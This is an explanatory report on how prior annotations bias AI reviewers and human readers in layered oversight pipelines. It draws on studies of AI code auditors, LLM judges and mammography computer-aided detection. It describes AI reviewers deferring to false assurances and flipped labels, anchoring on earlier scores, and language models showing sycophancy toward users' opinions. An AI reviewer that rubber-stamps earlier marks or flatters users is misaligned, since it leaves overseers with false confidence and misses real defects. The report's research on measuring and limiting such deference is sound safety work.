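# How earlier annotations bias AI reviewers in layered oversight

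## What a layered review pipeline is and how earlier marks enter it

Layered review means passing an item through several reviewers in turn before anyone acts on it. The item can be a code change, a message to customers, a medical image or a draft answer. A reviewer can be a person, an ordinary program or an AI reviewer, which is a language model used as a judge, auditor or checker. Organisations use several reviewers because each one misses things that the next may catch.

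In many such pipelines, the later reviewer sees both the item and any marks that earlier stages left on it, such as a flag, highlight, score, label, verdict or note. Each such mark is a prior annotation. In a blind review, the reviewer sees no prior annotations. Deference is the change in a reviewer's verdict towards a prior annotation, compared with its blind verdict or a matched control on the same item.

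### One code change and four reviewers

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave AI code auditors a function from GPAC, an open-source multimedia program. The function uses a number called pps_id to find a place in memory. Line 11 rejects values above 255 but not negative ones, which can make the program access memory it shouldn't. Adding one condition to that line fixes the bug. Suppose a programmer submits the unfixed version as a pull request, the usual way to propose a change to a shared project, and the project sends it through a scanner, two AI reviewers and a human.

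The scanner is a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Scanners commonly save their results in a format called SARIF, and GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning* lists the parts of the file that the site uses, including a file and line, a message, a severity level (note, warning or error), a rating of how often the rule behind the alert is right, and for security rules a score of up to 10. A good scanner would mark the memory access in the GPAC function, with a message that the index has no lower limit and perhaps a score of 8.1, which GitHub labels "high".

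The first AI reviewer comes next. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a commercial product, describes how one works. Several language-model agents run in parallel, each looking for a different class of bug. A verification step then tests each candidate against the code's behaviour to filter out false positives. The surviving findings are posted on the pull request as comments on particular lines, each with a severity tag and a collapsed explanation of how the model verified the problem. If the agents find nothing, the status display shows that they detected no issues. In either case, the result neither approves nor blocks the change.

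The pull request now carries two layers of marks, and vendors increasingly show them side by side. GitHub brought the output of static-analysis tools into its AI review (*Linter integration with Copilot code review now in public preview*, 2025). It later placed AI findings beside those of CodeQL, its own scanner, with a label to tell them apart (*Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests*, 2026).

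The second AI reviewer may come from another vendor, or it may be the first one running again after the programmer has pushed a correction. If the pipeline gives it the whole pull request, it reads the code, the scanner's alert and the first reviewer's comments as one text. Sometimes the earlier review also changes the reviewer's instructions. Anthropic suggests that teams write a rule for repeat reviews, for example that the reviewer should post only important new findings after the first review. The second reviewer adds its own comments and, in some pipelines, a verdict.

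The human gets all of it and makes the decision. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says approval remains "a human call". It also gives figures that suggest the reviewing load. Code output per engineer at the company had grown by 200% in a year, and the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the AI reviewer was introduced. Of changes with more than 1,000 lines, 84% drew findings, with an average of 7.5.

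Layered review is used in content moderation as well as code audit. A cheap classifier often labels a message first, and a stronger model then checks it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) took messages from a compliance system that sorts marketing campaigns into compliant, drifting and prohibited, and had a second model re-examine them with and without the first label. They also studied scoring loops, in which a judge model grades a draft from 0 to 5. Any draft that scores under 4 goes back for revision, and the new version returns with its attempt number and last score attached. Accepted drafts leave the loop, so every earlier score a judge sees is a failing one.

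Alert triage differs in that the earlier annotation is itself under review. A scanner raises alarms, and a language model decides which ones deserve a person's time. There is demand for this because developers cite false positives as a main reason for not using scanners, as Liu and Gao point out. They also cite work in which coding agents filtered out most false positives at the risk of suppressing real vulnerabilities. The model can judge the code without seeing the alarm's wording or score, but it looks at that code only because an alarm flagged it.

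### What the marks claim

Earlier annotations contain different kinds of claims, and how a later reviewer could test them depends on the kind. The table gives an example of each for the GPAC function.

| Claim | Example | What a later reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A location | A highlight on the memory access | Read that line closely; the highlight is no guide to the other lines |
| A concern | "The index has no lower limit" | Search for the missing condition |
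| An assurance | "An earlier line rules out negative values" | Go to the earlier line and read it |
| A score | 8.1 out of 10 | Only form its own estimate, since the number contains no reasons |
| A verdict | "Vulnerable" or "safe" | Only repeat the whole review |
| Nothing | No mark anywhere | Find out, if possible, whether anyone looked |

Real marks usually combine several of these. A SARIF alert includes a location, a concern and often a score. In Liu and Gao's experiment, the notes for each risky operation listed the conditions that hold whenever the program reaches it and what the function fails to guarantee, so one note could contain both an assurance and a concern.

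Any earlier annotation can be wrong. A false alarm reports a problem where there is none, such as a note on the repaired GPAC function that the lower limit is still missing. A false assurance marks something as safe or already checked when it is not. Liu and Gao fabricated one for the unrepaired function, a note that line 12 checks pps_id for negative values. Line 12 contains only "return -1", so a reviewer who read it would see at once that the note was wrong.

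The absence of a mark is harder to handle because it has so many possible causes. The SARIF fields that GitHub uses include none for "checked and passed", although the wider standard has one, so sound code and unexamined code both go unmarked. CodeQL does not support every language, and until GitHub added AI detections, some code had no built-in scanning at all. GitHub also leaves an alert out of the pull request's check results if any of the lines it identifies is outside the change. Teams can tell Anthropic's reviewer to post no findings for certain files. These cases can look alike to someone reading the pull request, and changes without findings are common. Anthropic's system reported findings on only 31% of changes with fewer than 50 lines.

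It is reasonable to treat the absence of marks as a good sign. If a tool marks most items, many of them falsely, an unmarked item is less likely to have a problem, but it may still have defects that the tool cannot detect.

### Two errors a reviewer can inherit

Psychologists studying cockpit automation named two errors that people can make when they rely on an automated aid. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, the scanner might overlook the missing condition in GPAC, and the second AI reviewer, finding no alert, might clear a function that it would have flagged without seeing the scanner's results. A commission error is taking a wrong action by following the aid, as when a reviewer blocks the repaired function because of a false alarm. A false assurance has features of both, because the reviewer follows a wrong statement, as in a commission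 error, and misses a defect, as in an omission error.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's output in place of one's own checking, is behind both. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, credit the phrase to a 1998 study of pilots in simulated flight. But the abstract of that study, *Automation Bias* by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, already calls automation bias "a recently documented factor". Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes four years of joint work with Mosier on phenomena the two groups had been calling automation bias. The term seems to have come from this collaboration in the 1990s rather than from any single paper.

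One experiment in Skitka's report shows both errors. Eighty students flew simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. On six events the aid failed to announce the event, and students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On six others the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average.

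### Sensitivity, specificity, threshold and independence

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a reviewer catches, and specificity is the share of sound items that it clears. Both are needed to describe a reviewer, since one that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

A reviewer's threshold is how much suspicion it needs before it flags an item, which is distinct from how well it tells good items from bad. Liu and Gao ran one DeepSeek model on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, with step-by-step reasoning off and then on, and without showing it any notes. It flagged 45% of the vulnerable functions without reasoning and 78% with it. The overall share of functions flagged implies that it also flagged about 27% of the repaired functions without reasoning and about 60% with it. The gap was 18 points both times, so reasoning made the model more likely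 to flag either version but hardly any better at telling them apart. A prior annotation can have a similar effect, so a change in the number of flags isn't enough to tell whether a reviewer's judgement has improved.

A reviewer's decision threshold can shift before they see any mark. Alberdi and colleagues conjecture that readers who know they will see a computer's marks let some ambiguous cases pass at first look, even though they would have called those patients back without the aid.

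Reviewers can be strictly or practically independent. They are strictly independent if knowing one reviewer's errors does not help predict another's. Two strictly independent reviewers who each miss one defect in five will both miss only one in twenty-five, whereas a second reviewer who misses the same defects as the first catches nothing new. Pipeline designers can enforce only practical independence, which means that no reviewer sees another's judgement before recording its own. This does not guarantee strict independence, since two copies of one model can review the GPAC function blind and overlook the same missing condition.

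### Why mammography is a useful comparison

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, is software that marks suspicious areas on medical images for a human reader. In breast screening, where such tools have been available since 1998, the reader normally interprets the X-ray first, then turns on the CAD marks, checks for anything overlooked and decides whether to recall the patient for tests. The clinical papers call these marks "prompts", but this report uses that word for the text given to a language model. As Alberdi and colleagues explain, a CAD mark is meant only to show where to look, and the reader makes the diagnosis. This is closely parallel to AI review because the reader sees a machine's marks on an image whose correct diagnosis is later established, for instance by biopsy. Researchers can show readers the same images with and without marks and measure what changes when a mark is false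 or a cancer is unmarked. They have been doing so for two decades, and their results vary considerably between studies.

The main difference between the mammography studies and AI review is that the mammography readers are human. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), both experts and novices grow complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. A language model reading one function has no competing tasks, so if it defers, the cause may be quite different. A blind verdict is also easier to get from a model, because a fresh call carries no memory of the last one unless someone supplies it. The mammography studies are therefore a better guide to which situations to test than to how large the effects in AI reviewers will be.

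### Information against a separate judgement

Later reviewers can still benefit from seeing earlier marks. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it, even though they missed far more of the events that the aid did not flag. An accurate alert on the GPAC function is evidence, and a reviewer who never sees it may miss the bug. Even bare scores can be useful. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that earlier scores can help human raters calibrate when individual ratings are noisy.

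A second review adds value only to the extent that it is a separate judgement. A reviewer that always adopted the first verdict would leave the pipeline exactly as accurate as its first stage, and Anthropic's review product costs $15 to $25 per review on average. It would also mislead the human at the end, who could reasonably take agreement between two reviewers as stronger evidence than one reviewer's verdict.

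## How deference is measured and how much of it is warranted

To test whether a second reviewer forms a separate judgement, an experimenter can hold the item fixed, change only the annotation and compare the verdicts. For the unrepaired GPAC function, an AI reviewer would give one verdict without notes and another with the false assurance about line 12. The code is identical, so if the verdict changes from "vulnerable" to "safe", either the note caused the change or the reviewer is inconsistent.

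Liu and Gao note that language models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the least random setting. Experimenters therefore compare the share of each verdict over many items, which is more useful than repeating calls on the same few. Kapetanovic and colleagues collected 185,271 valid scores in their main experiment, but for only 20 texts, so they based their margins of error on the variation between texts.

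The blind and annotated verdicts also have to come from the same version of the model, because an upgrade alone could change the verdicts. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models as essay graders, found that upgrading to a newer version in the same model family could shift scores by up to 13% of the scale.

Even with one model, an annotated prompt differs from a blind one in more than the claim it contains. Kapetanovic and colleagues used three prompts: one without any history, one with a notice that the text was a revision, and one that also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The last prompt adds two fields, so its effect can't be attributed to the score alone. Separating the effects of the two fields would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number. Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same operations, which isolates the effect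 of a note being false. A designer deciding whether to pass notes on needs to know the effect of showing a note at all, which a blind baseline gives.

### The five test conditions

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) combined several of these comparisons in one design. They asked language models which of two summaries of a document was better, or whether the two were tied. The annotations were labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional program that extracts sentences from the document. The labels contained no judgment about which summary was better.

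| Condition | What the judge sees | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | No labels | The judge's own preference, as a baseline |
| True label | The correct author of each summary | The effect of correct information about authorship |
| Flipped label | The same two labels, swapped | Whether the preference follows the label or the text |
| Placebo | A credible badge that contains no information | The effect of official-looking text as such |
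| Flipped label, then truth | Swapped labels first, correct ones after the verdict | Whether the judge revises its verdict when the labels change |

Comparing true and flipped labels isolates the effect of the labels especially well because both prompts contain the same words. But if language models write better summaries, a judge that follows the label may be acting sensibly. For most of their tests, Tapwal and colleagues therefore had one language model write two paraphrases of the same summary and labelled them differently. Neither label then helps to identify the better text, so any consistent shift towards one of them is deference. Safety review has no exact equivalent, since a label such as "safe" is itself a claim about the answer. The tester needs items whose true status is known, so that a flipped label is definitely wrong.

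Tapwal and colleagues measure the movement with a label-directed shift:

label-directed shift = P(verdict the label favours | label shown) − P(same verdict | blind), or zero if the difference is negative

They also divide this shift by the total movement towards any outcome, but the resulting ratio is harder to interpret. If a judge never declares a tie, its verdicts can only move one way or the other, so the ratio is either 0 or about 1, no matter how few verdicts changed. The shift itself is a better measure of how much a label matters.

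The last condition has its own measure, the probability that the verdict after the reveal differs from the verdict under flipped labels. A high value suggests that the labels affected the verdict, but not that the revision was a mistake, since a judge misled by a false label should reconsider when it learns the truth. None of the five conditions has the judge reconsider without new labels, so the measure also counts any changes caused by the second request itself.

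### Counting the verdicts that change

When the true answers are known, the tester can also count mistakes. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this for their marketing messages with two rates:

correction rate = first-stage errors that the reviewer puts right ÷ all first-stage errors

induced-error rate = correct blind verdicts that change to the wrong label shown ÷ all correct blind verdicts

A low correction rate may only mean that the items are hard. The evidence of deference is a lower correction rate when the reviewer can see the first label than when it reviews blind. The induced-error rate includes this comparison because it is the share of correct blind verdicts that change to a wrong label when the reviewer sees that label. When Kapetanovic and colleagues showed a reviewer deliberately wrong labels, 17 of its 167 correct blind verdicts changed to the label shown, a rate of 10.2%.

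Rates that start from the blind verdict can exaggerate deference, though. Suppose a reviewer has an independent 80% chance of judging each item correctly on each run. Of the items it judged correctly on the first run, it will get about a fifth wrong on the second through regression to the mean, even if nobody shows it anything. Liu and Gao dropped an analysis of this type after finding that neutral changes to the prompt changed a similar number of verdicts. Researchers can correct for this by adding a second blind run, to measure how many verdicts change anyway, or by counting over all items, including those the reviewer got wrong when blind. Across all 219 items in Kapetanovic and colleagues' study, verdicts matching the wrong label rose from 25 to 41, so random switching explains little of the effect.

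Liu and Gao's own measures count over all items and keep the two directions apart:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), on vulnerable functions

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), on repaired functions

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

A shift of 1 means the false notes turned every verdict towards their claim, and a shift of 0 means they had the same effect as true notes. A negative shift means they turned verdicts away from their claim, which happens when a false alarm leads the reviewer to a line where it finds the check reported missing. The asymmetry is positive if false assurances pull verdicts towards their claim more than false alarms do, as Liu and Gao found for most of their models.

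Accuracy alone can hide a reviewer's deference to earlier annotations. Suppose a hypothetical reviewer that flags nearly everything is tested on 100 vulnerable and 100 sound functions, first without labels and then with the same label on every function.

| Label on every function | Vulnerable functions flagged | Sound functions flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 94 | 52% |
| "Safe" | 68 | 64 | 52% |
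| "Vulnerable" | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The "safe" label changed 60 of 200 verdicts without affecting accuracy, because the reviewer dropped one false alarm for every defect it newly missed. The reviewer followed the "vulnerable" label every time, but accuracy fell by only two points because few verdicts had to change to match it.

Measured against the blind verdicts, the assurance shift is 0.30 and the alarm shift is 0.06. These shifts show deference that accuracy concealed, but the asymmetry of 0.24 is misleading because the reviewer had only six sound functions left to flag, and it followed the alarm on all six. Liu and Gao acknowledge that the size of their measure depends on how much room the verdicts have to shift. Dividing each shift by the available room gives 31% for assurances and 100% for alarms, which reverses the order, although a percentage based on six functions is weak evidence.

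*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses two related measures of how cues, such as an earlier verdict or a description of the programmer, affect a reviewer. The recall gap is the share of vulnerable code flagged under an alarming cue minus the share flagged under a reassuring one. The false-positive gap is the same difference for sound code. If the two gaps are equal, as they nearly were there, the cue has changed only the reviewer's threshold for flagging code.

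A gap near zero doesn't prove that a cue had no effect. When Shahriar and colleagues attributed code to a junior developer instead of a senior security engineer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 newly flagged 12 vulnerable functions and newly cleared 15. They interpret this as two real effects cancelling out. But random changes in the model's verdicts would look much the same, and only repeating the run under one of the two cues could distinguish the two explanations.

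### How much a reviewer should defer

All these measures count changed verdicts, even when the annotation was good evidence and the change was sensible. Shahriar and colleagues accept that a changed verdict alone does not establish bias. They argue that their models were biased because alarming cues increased false positives almost as much as detections, whereas models that were simply reading more closely should find nothing wrong with sound code.

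False alarms after an earlier "vulnerable" verdict don't by themselves show that a reviewer defers too much. A perfectly rational reviewer would also raise its estimate for every item with that mark, and some sound items would then cross its threshold. Shahriar and colleagues report more persuasive evidence, which is that models facing an alarming cue often invented a defect and missed the real one. They paired the same code with both verdicts, so the labels contained no information, but the models had no way to know that. How much deference was warranted therefore depends on how reliable the models had reason to think the source was.

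Bayes' rule gives the right amount when the source's error rates are known. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that an item is defective divided by the chance that it is sound, so that a 20% chance is odds of 0.25:

odds after the annotation = odds before × likelihood ratio

An annotation's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it on a defective item divided by the probability of seeing it on a sound one. For a mark, this equals sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), as the clinical tutorial *Likelihood ratios* explains. When there is no mark, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity.

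A hypothetical tool with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.27 catches 90% of defects but also marks 73% of sound items. A mark multiplies the odds of a defect by 0.90 ÷ 0.73, or about 1.23, and the absence of a mark multiplies them by 0.10 ÷ 0.27, or about 0.37. If 200 of 1,000 items are defective, the tool marks 180 of them and 584 sound items, leaving 20 defective and 216 sound items unmarked. A mark therefore raises the chance of a defect from 20% to only 24%, while the absence of a mark lowers it to 8%. A rational reviewer would barely change their estimate when this tool marks an item but would lower it substantially when it doesn't.

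That holds only if the tool examined every item it left unmarked. Suppose it skips half of all items at random and leaves no record of which. It then leaves 55% of defective items and 63.5% of sound ones unmarked, and the likelihood ratio for a missing mark rises from 0.37 to 0.87. A missing mark is now almost no evidence that an item is sound, even though the tool is as accurate as before on the items it examines.

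If a reviewer states probabilities, these ratios provide a direct test of excess deference. Suppose it puts the chance of a defect at 20% when blind and at 50% after seeing one of this tool's marks. Its odds have gone from 0.25 to 1, so it has treated the mark as multiplying the odds by 4 when the correct factor is 1.23. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, used the logarithm of the same quantity to measure sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users:

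log-odds change = log(odds after) − log(odds before)

For a rational reviewer, this equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

Atwell and colleagues designed a benchmark to work without known error rates or true answers. They asked each model how likely an outcome was, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. From these answers they calculated what the model's estimate of the outcome should be after seeing the evidence, and compared that with the estimate it gave. They also attributed the same opinion to either a named third party or the user, which separates the weight a model gives to an opinion from the extra weight it gives to the user's. A pipeline tester could do the same by attributing one annotation to different tools.

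Because the benchmark tests consistency rather than accuracy, a reviewer that wrongly believes a scanner is almost perfect can pass while deferring far too much. Extra deference can also move a model closer to the benchmark. Atwell and colleagues found that models that underreacted to evidence often came closer to the rational answer when the user's opinion pushed them in that direction, which they regard as being right for the wrong reason.

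### When the tool and the reviewer make the same mistakes

The factors of 1.23 and 0.37 are correct for a reviewer with no other information about the item. But a reviewer has usually read the item, so it should estimate how likely the annotation is given the reviewer's own verdict. The annotation adds less information if the tool and the reviewer tend to make errors on the same items.

Suppose the reviewer in this example, working blind, clears 50 of the 200 defective items and 600 of the 800 sound ones. If its errors are unrelated to the tool's, the tool leaves 5 of those 50 and 162 of those 600 unmarked, and the ratio is still 0.37. Now suppose the two tend to make errors on the same items, and the tool leaves 12 of the 50 and 196 of the 600 unmarked. It also marks 180 of the 200 sound items that the reviewer wrongly flagged, compared with 146 if their errors were unrelated. The tool's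 overall sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, but all four factors move closer to 1, the value at which an annotation has no weight.

| Reviewer's blind verdict | Tool | Factor if errors are unrelated | Factor if errors overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | Silent | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Cleared | Mark | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Flagged | Silent | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Flagged | Mark | 1.23 | 1.05 |

Agreement between the reviewer and the tool loses the most evidential value. When the reviewer has cleared an item and the tool hasn't flagged it either, the missing flag lowers the odds of a problem by about a quarter instead of nearly two-thirds.

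Medical statisticians call this problem conditional dependence. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes independence between two tests, given the patient's true condition, as a strong assumption. The assumption is tempting because studies often evaluate each test separately, which cannot show how far the tests' errors overlap. Developers who measure each stage of a pipeline on its own benchmark have the same problem. To find the right weights, they need both stages' blind verdicts on the same items, with known answers.

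The overlap probably depends on how alike the reviewers are. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and several image classifiers label the same 4,800 images. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's confidence scores and a classifier's, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. These were older image classifiers, so the numbers may not apply to language models. If the same pattern holds for language models, an AI reviewer should give another model's annotation less weight than a human reviewer should.

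### When showing an annotation pays

An ideal Bayesian reviewer never does worse on average for seeing an annotation, because it can give a useless one no weight. Real reviewers can do worse, and in two different ways. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate them for people who receive advice from an AI. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the advice when it differs from the person's own judgement:

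reliance = P(final decision matches the advice | advice differs from own judgement)

Some of the loss comes from following advice too often or too rarely. The rest, called discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong items.

Suppose a reviewer's blind verdict and an annotation disagree on 100 items, and the annotation is right on 60 of them. A reviewer that could always tell which was right would follow the annotation 60 times and be right on all 100 items. One that also followed it 60 times, but chose the items at random, would be right on only about 52. Both reviewers defer at the ideal rate, so a tester who measured only that rate would find nothing wrong with the second, even though it would be right more often if it always followed the annotation.

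Pipeline designers can rarely make a reviewer ideal, but they can choose what it sees. Let *q* be the probability that an annotation is right. Let *G* be the reviewer's gain in accuracy, compared with blind review, from seeing a right annotation, and *L* its loss from seeing a wrong one. On average, showing the annotation changes accuracy by *q* × *G* − (1 − *q*) × *L*. It pays only if

*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *L*, which is the same as *q* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

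With a gain of 0.03 and a loss of 0.20, *q* must exceed 0.20 ÷ 0.23, or about 0.87, so annotations that are right five times out of six (about 0.83) would make this reviewer worse.

The relevant *q* is the one for the particular kind of annotation, on the items the pipeline receives. When the invented tool examines every item, its marks are right only 24% of the time, but 92% of the items it leaves unmarked are sound. If the pipeline added an explicit note to those unmarked items, such as "checked, nothing found", the note would barely pass the test, improving accuracy by about one verdict in a hundred. Unlike the likelihood ratios, both percentages would change if defects became rarer or more common.

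The rule so far treats a missed defect and a false alarm as equally bad. In security review, a miss is usually worse, so suppose it is ten times as bad. A false assurance leads to misses, while a true one only prevents false alarms, so the loss from assurances is multiplied by ten and *q* must exceed 2.00 ÷ 2.03, or about 0.985. The "nothing found" note now falls well below this threshold. For alarms, the gain is multiplied by ten instead, because a true alarm prevents a miss. With the same *G* and *L*, an alarm is worth showing if it is right more than 40% of the time. It may therefore be better for a pipeline to show the reviewer a tool's alarms and withhold its assurances, even if the assurances are right far more often.

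*G* and *L* are harder to measure than to use. Liu and Gao found that true notes raised accuracy by about 0.02 and that false assurances lowered detection by up to 0.19, which is close to the values in the example. But they measured that loss relative to true notes, while the rule uses the loss relative to blind review. The gain is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.03 to +0.07 for one of their models. If the gain were 0.07 and the loss 0.20, an annotation would need to be right about 74% of the time to be worth showing. If the gain were zero, even annotations from a tool that is almost never wrong would not be worth showing.

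## What human readers miss when the computer marks nothing

A pipeline designer can hide a tool's alarms and assurances from a later reader. The absence of a mark is harder to hide, because a reader who knows the tool has run will notice that it marked nothing. Mammography researchers have measured how this affects readers by showing them cancers that a computer had missed.

### The same cancers with and without CAD

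In a British clinical trial, 50 film readers read 180 cases twice, once with marks from the CAD tool R2 ImageChecker and once without. The marks made no significant difference to the readers' average sensitivity or specificity. But the tool had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to study how readers respond to its failures. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. The tool had marked ten of these cancers correctly, marked only the wrong part of the image for 11, and marked nothing for the other nine.

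Twenty readers from the trial judged the new cases with CAD. They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, compared with 76% for readers using CAD in the trial. Either the tool's failures had misled them or the cases were unusually hard. To find out which, Alberdi and colleagues showed the same cases without CAD to 19 different readers, who recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

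| Type of case | Cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, marked | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, unmarked | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for unmarked cancers. Seven of the nine were each missed by at least 18 of the 20 readers with CAD, and all 20 missed two of them. Without CAD, six readers recalled one of those two and four recalled the other. Readers with CAD also made fewer false recalls, although the difference was significant only for unmarked normal cases. Across the unmarked cases, the average reader with CAD missed about two more cancers and avoided about one false recall.

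The cases were also hard. Six experienced readers from the second group looked at the cancers again, this time knowing where each one was, and Alberdi and colleagues used their answers to classify six of the 30 cancers as probably invisible on the X-ray. With those six cancers excluded, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, against 54% for readers without it. For cancers marked in the wrong place, the figures were 55% and 67%. Both differences remained significant.

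Removing those cases may have been too cautious. Four of the six were unmarked, and readers without CAD recalled these four about 36% of the time, based on the published percentages. That is three times as often as they recalled unmarked normal cases, so something in the images probably looked suspicious. Readers with CAD recalled the same four only about 6% of the time, no more often than they recalled unmarked normal cases.

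### How far the comparison can be trusted

Alberdi and colleagues planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The rest were radiographers and breast clinicians, who counted as less qualified in the trial. If qualifications made a difference, they should have favoured the group with CAD.

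A more serious problem is that the readers without CAD may simply have been more willing to recall patients. They recalled more women in every category, including those with correctly marked cancers, where CAD should have helped the other group. The difference for correctly marked cancers (90% against 81%) was not significant, but it is large enough to affect the interpretation. Odds are a fairer comparison than percentage points because rates near 100% have little room to rise. The odds of recall without CAD were 2.1 times the odds with CAD for correctly marked cancers, 3.2 times for unmarked cancers and 1.7 times for cancers marked in the wrong place.

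If the factor of 2.1 comes entirely from differences between the two groups of readers, the lack of a mark accounts for a further factor of only about 1.5, and misplaced marks did no additional harm. But CAD itself could have caused the general difference if readers let more ambiguous cases pass because they expected marks. The study can't separate these possibilities.

Experiments that compare the same readers under different conditions avoid this problem. In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng et al., 2001), seven radiologists read 120 cases in five display modes. One mode had no marks. The other four combined a sensitivity of 90% or 50% with an average of 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. Marks with high sensitivity and few false alarms improved the radiologists' performance. As the marks got worse, they missed significantly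 more abnormalities in unmarked areas.

*Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002) describes a test in which one radiologist ignored every marked area and reported only abnormalities elsewhere. The radiologist found 43% to 60% of the unmarked abnormalities, depending on the display mode, compared with 76% of abnormalities when the display had no marks. This gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect, but it comes from one reader, and part of the gap could arise because the abnormalities a tool misses are harder to find than average.

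Other laboratories have also found this pattern. *The message matters*, a later paper on CAD, calls it an over-reliance effect and cites experiments by Drew, Kunar and others. In those experiments, people missed more cancers when CAD failed to mark them than when they had no CAD.

### Irrational or out of date?

All 20 readers with CAD had used the tool in the earlier trial and knew it to be sensitive. Alberdi and colleagues did not warn them that it would miss two-thirds of the cancers in the new set, because a warning might have changed how they read. The readers may therefore have relied on the absence of marks as much as was justified in the trial.

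The calculations below use the case counts in the article's table, which lists 18 of the 30 normal cases in the new set as unmarked, giving the tool a specificity of 60%. The article's text puts it at 27%. The choice matters because, at 27%, an unmarked case in the new set would have been slightly more likely to be a cancer than a marked one.

| | Earlier trial, per set of 60 | New set of 60 |
|---|---|---|
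| Unmarked cancers | 1 to 2 | 9 |
| Unmarked normal cases | 6 to 11 | 18 |
| Cancers as a share of unmarked cases | About 15% | 33% |
| Cancers as a share of all cases | About 33% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio for an unmarked case | About 0.35 | 0.50 |

The trial's figures are approximate because the table gives only ranges for its three sets. The midpoints give a likelihood ratio of 0.35, and the extremes give ratios from 0.18 to 0.67.

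An unmarked case was more than twice as likely to be a cancer in the new set as in the trial, but much of that increase came from cancers being more common in the new set. The likelihood ratio, which excludes this effect, changed much less. The tool missed far more cancers in the new set, but it also left more normal cases unmarked, which partly offset the effect of the misses. Readers were still right to find an unmarked case somewhat reassuring, though the trial had led them to moderately overestimate how reassuring it was.

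Even so, the readers seem to have deferred too much. Without CAD, the average reader recalled about 4.1 of the nine unmarked cancers and 2.2 of the 18 unmarked normal cases, so about two in three of the unmarked cases recalled were cancers. If the trial's unmarked cancers were equally hard to see, the same recall rates would make that proportion about two in five in the trial, and plausibly anywhere from a quarter to just over a half. For comparison, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) reports that about one in three women recalled by the Dutch screening programme has cancer. Even a reader who remembered the trial perfectly would therefore have had good reason to recall most of the suspicious cases that the tool left unmarked.

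Cancer was far more common in both test sets than in real screening. Where cancer is rarer, the absence of a mark could reasonably lead readers to decide against recall more often. The calculation suggests that readers deferred too much to the computer in the experiment, but it doesn't show how much they should defer in a clinic.

The readers also had trouble noticing that the tool had changed. Only ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. Readers can recognize a false mark by checking it, but they can't tell that the tool has missed a cancer unless they find the cancer themselves.

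### A similar result with a newer AI tool

R2 ImageChecker is more than two decades old, and current tools are much more accurate. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers still miss more cancers when a modern tool fails. The experiment appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026 and in a conference abstract. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases again with a commercial AI system from Lunit. The system marked any region it gave a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100.

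The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14. Of the 20 normal cases, it falsely marked 14 and left six unmarked.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from ten cancers to between five and six. On the 14 normal cases with false marks, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they cleared between five and six cases instead of three. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives p-values of 0.002 and 0.004 for these changes. Taib and colleagues concluded that vendors should prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks.

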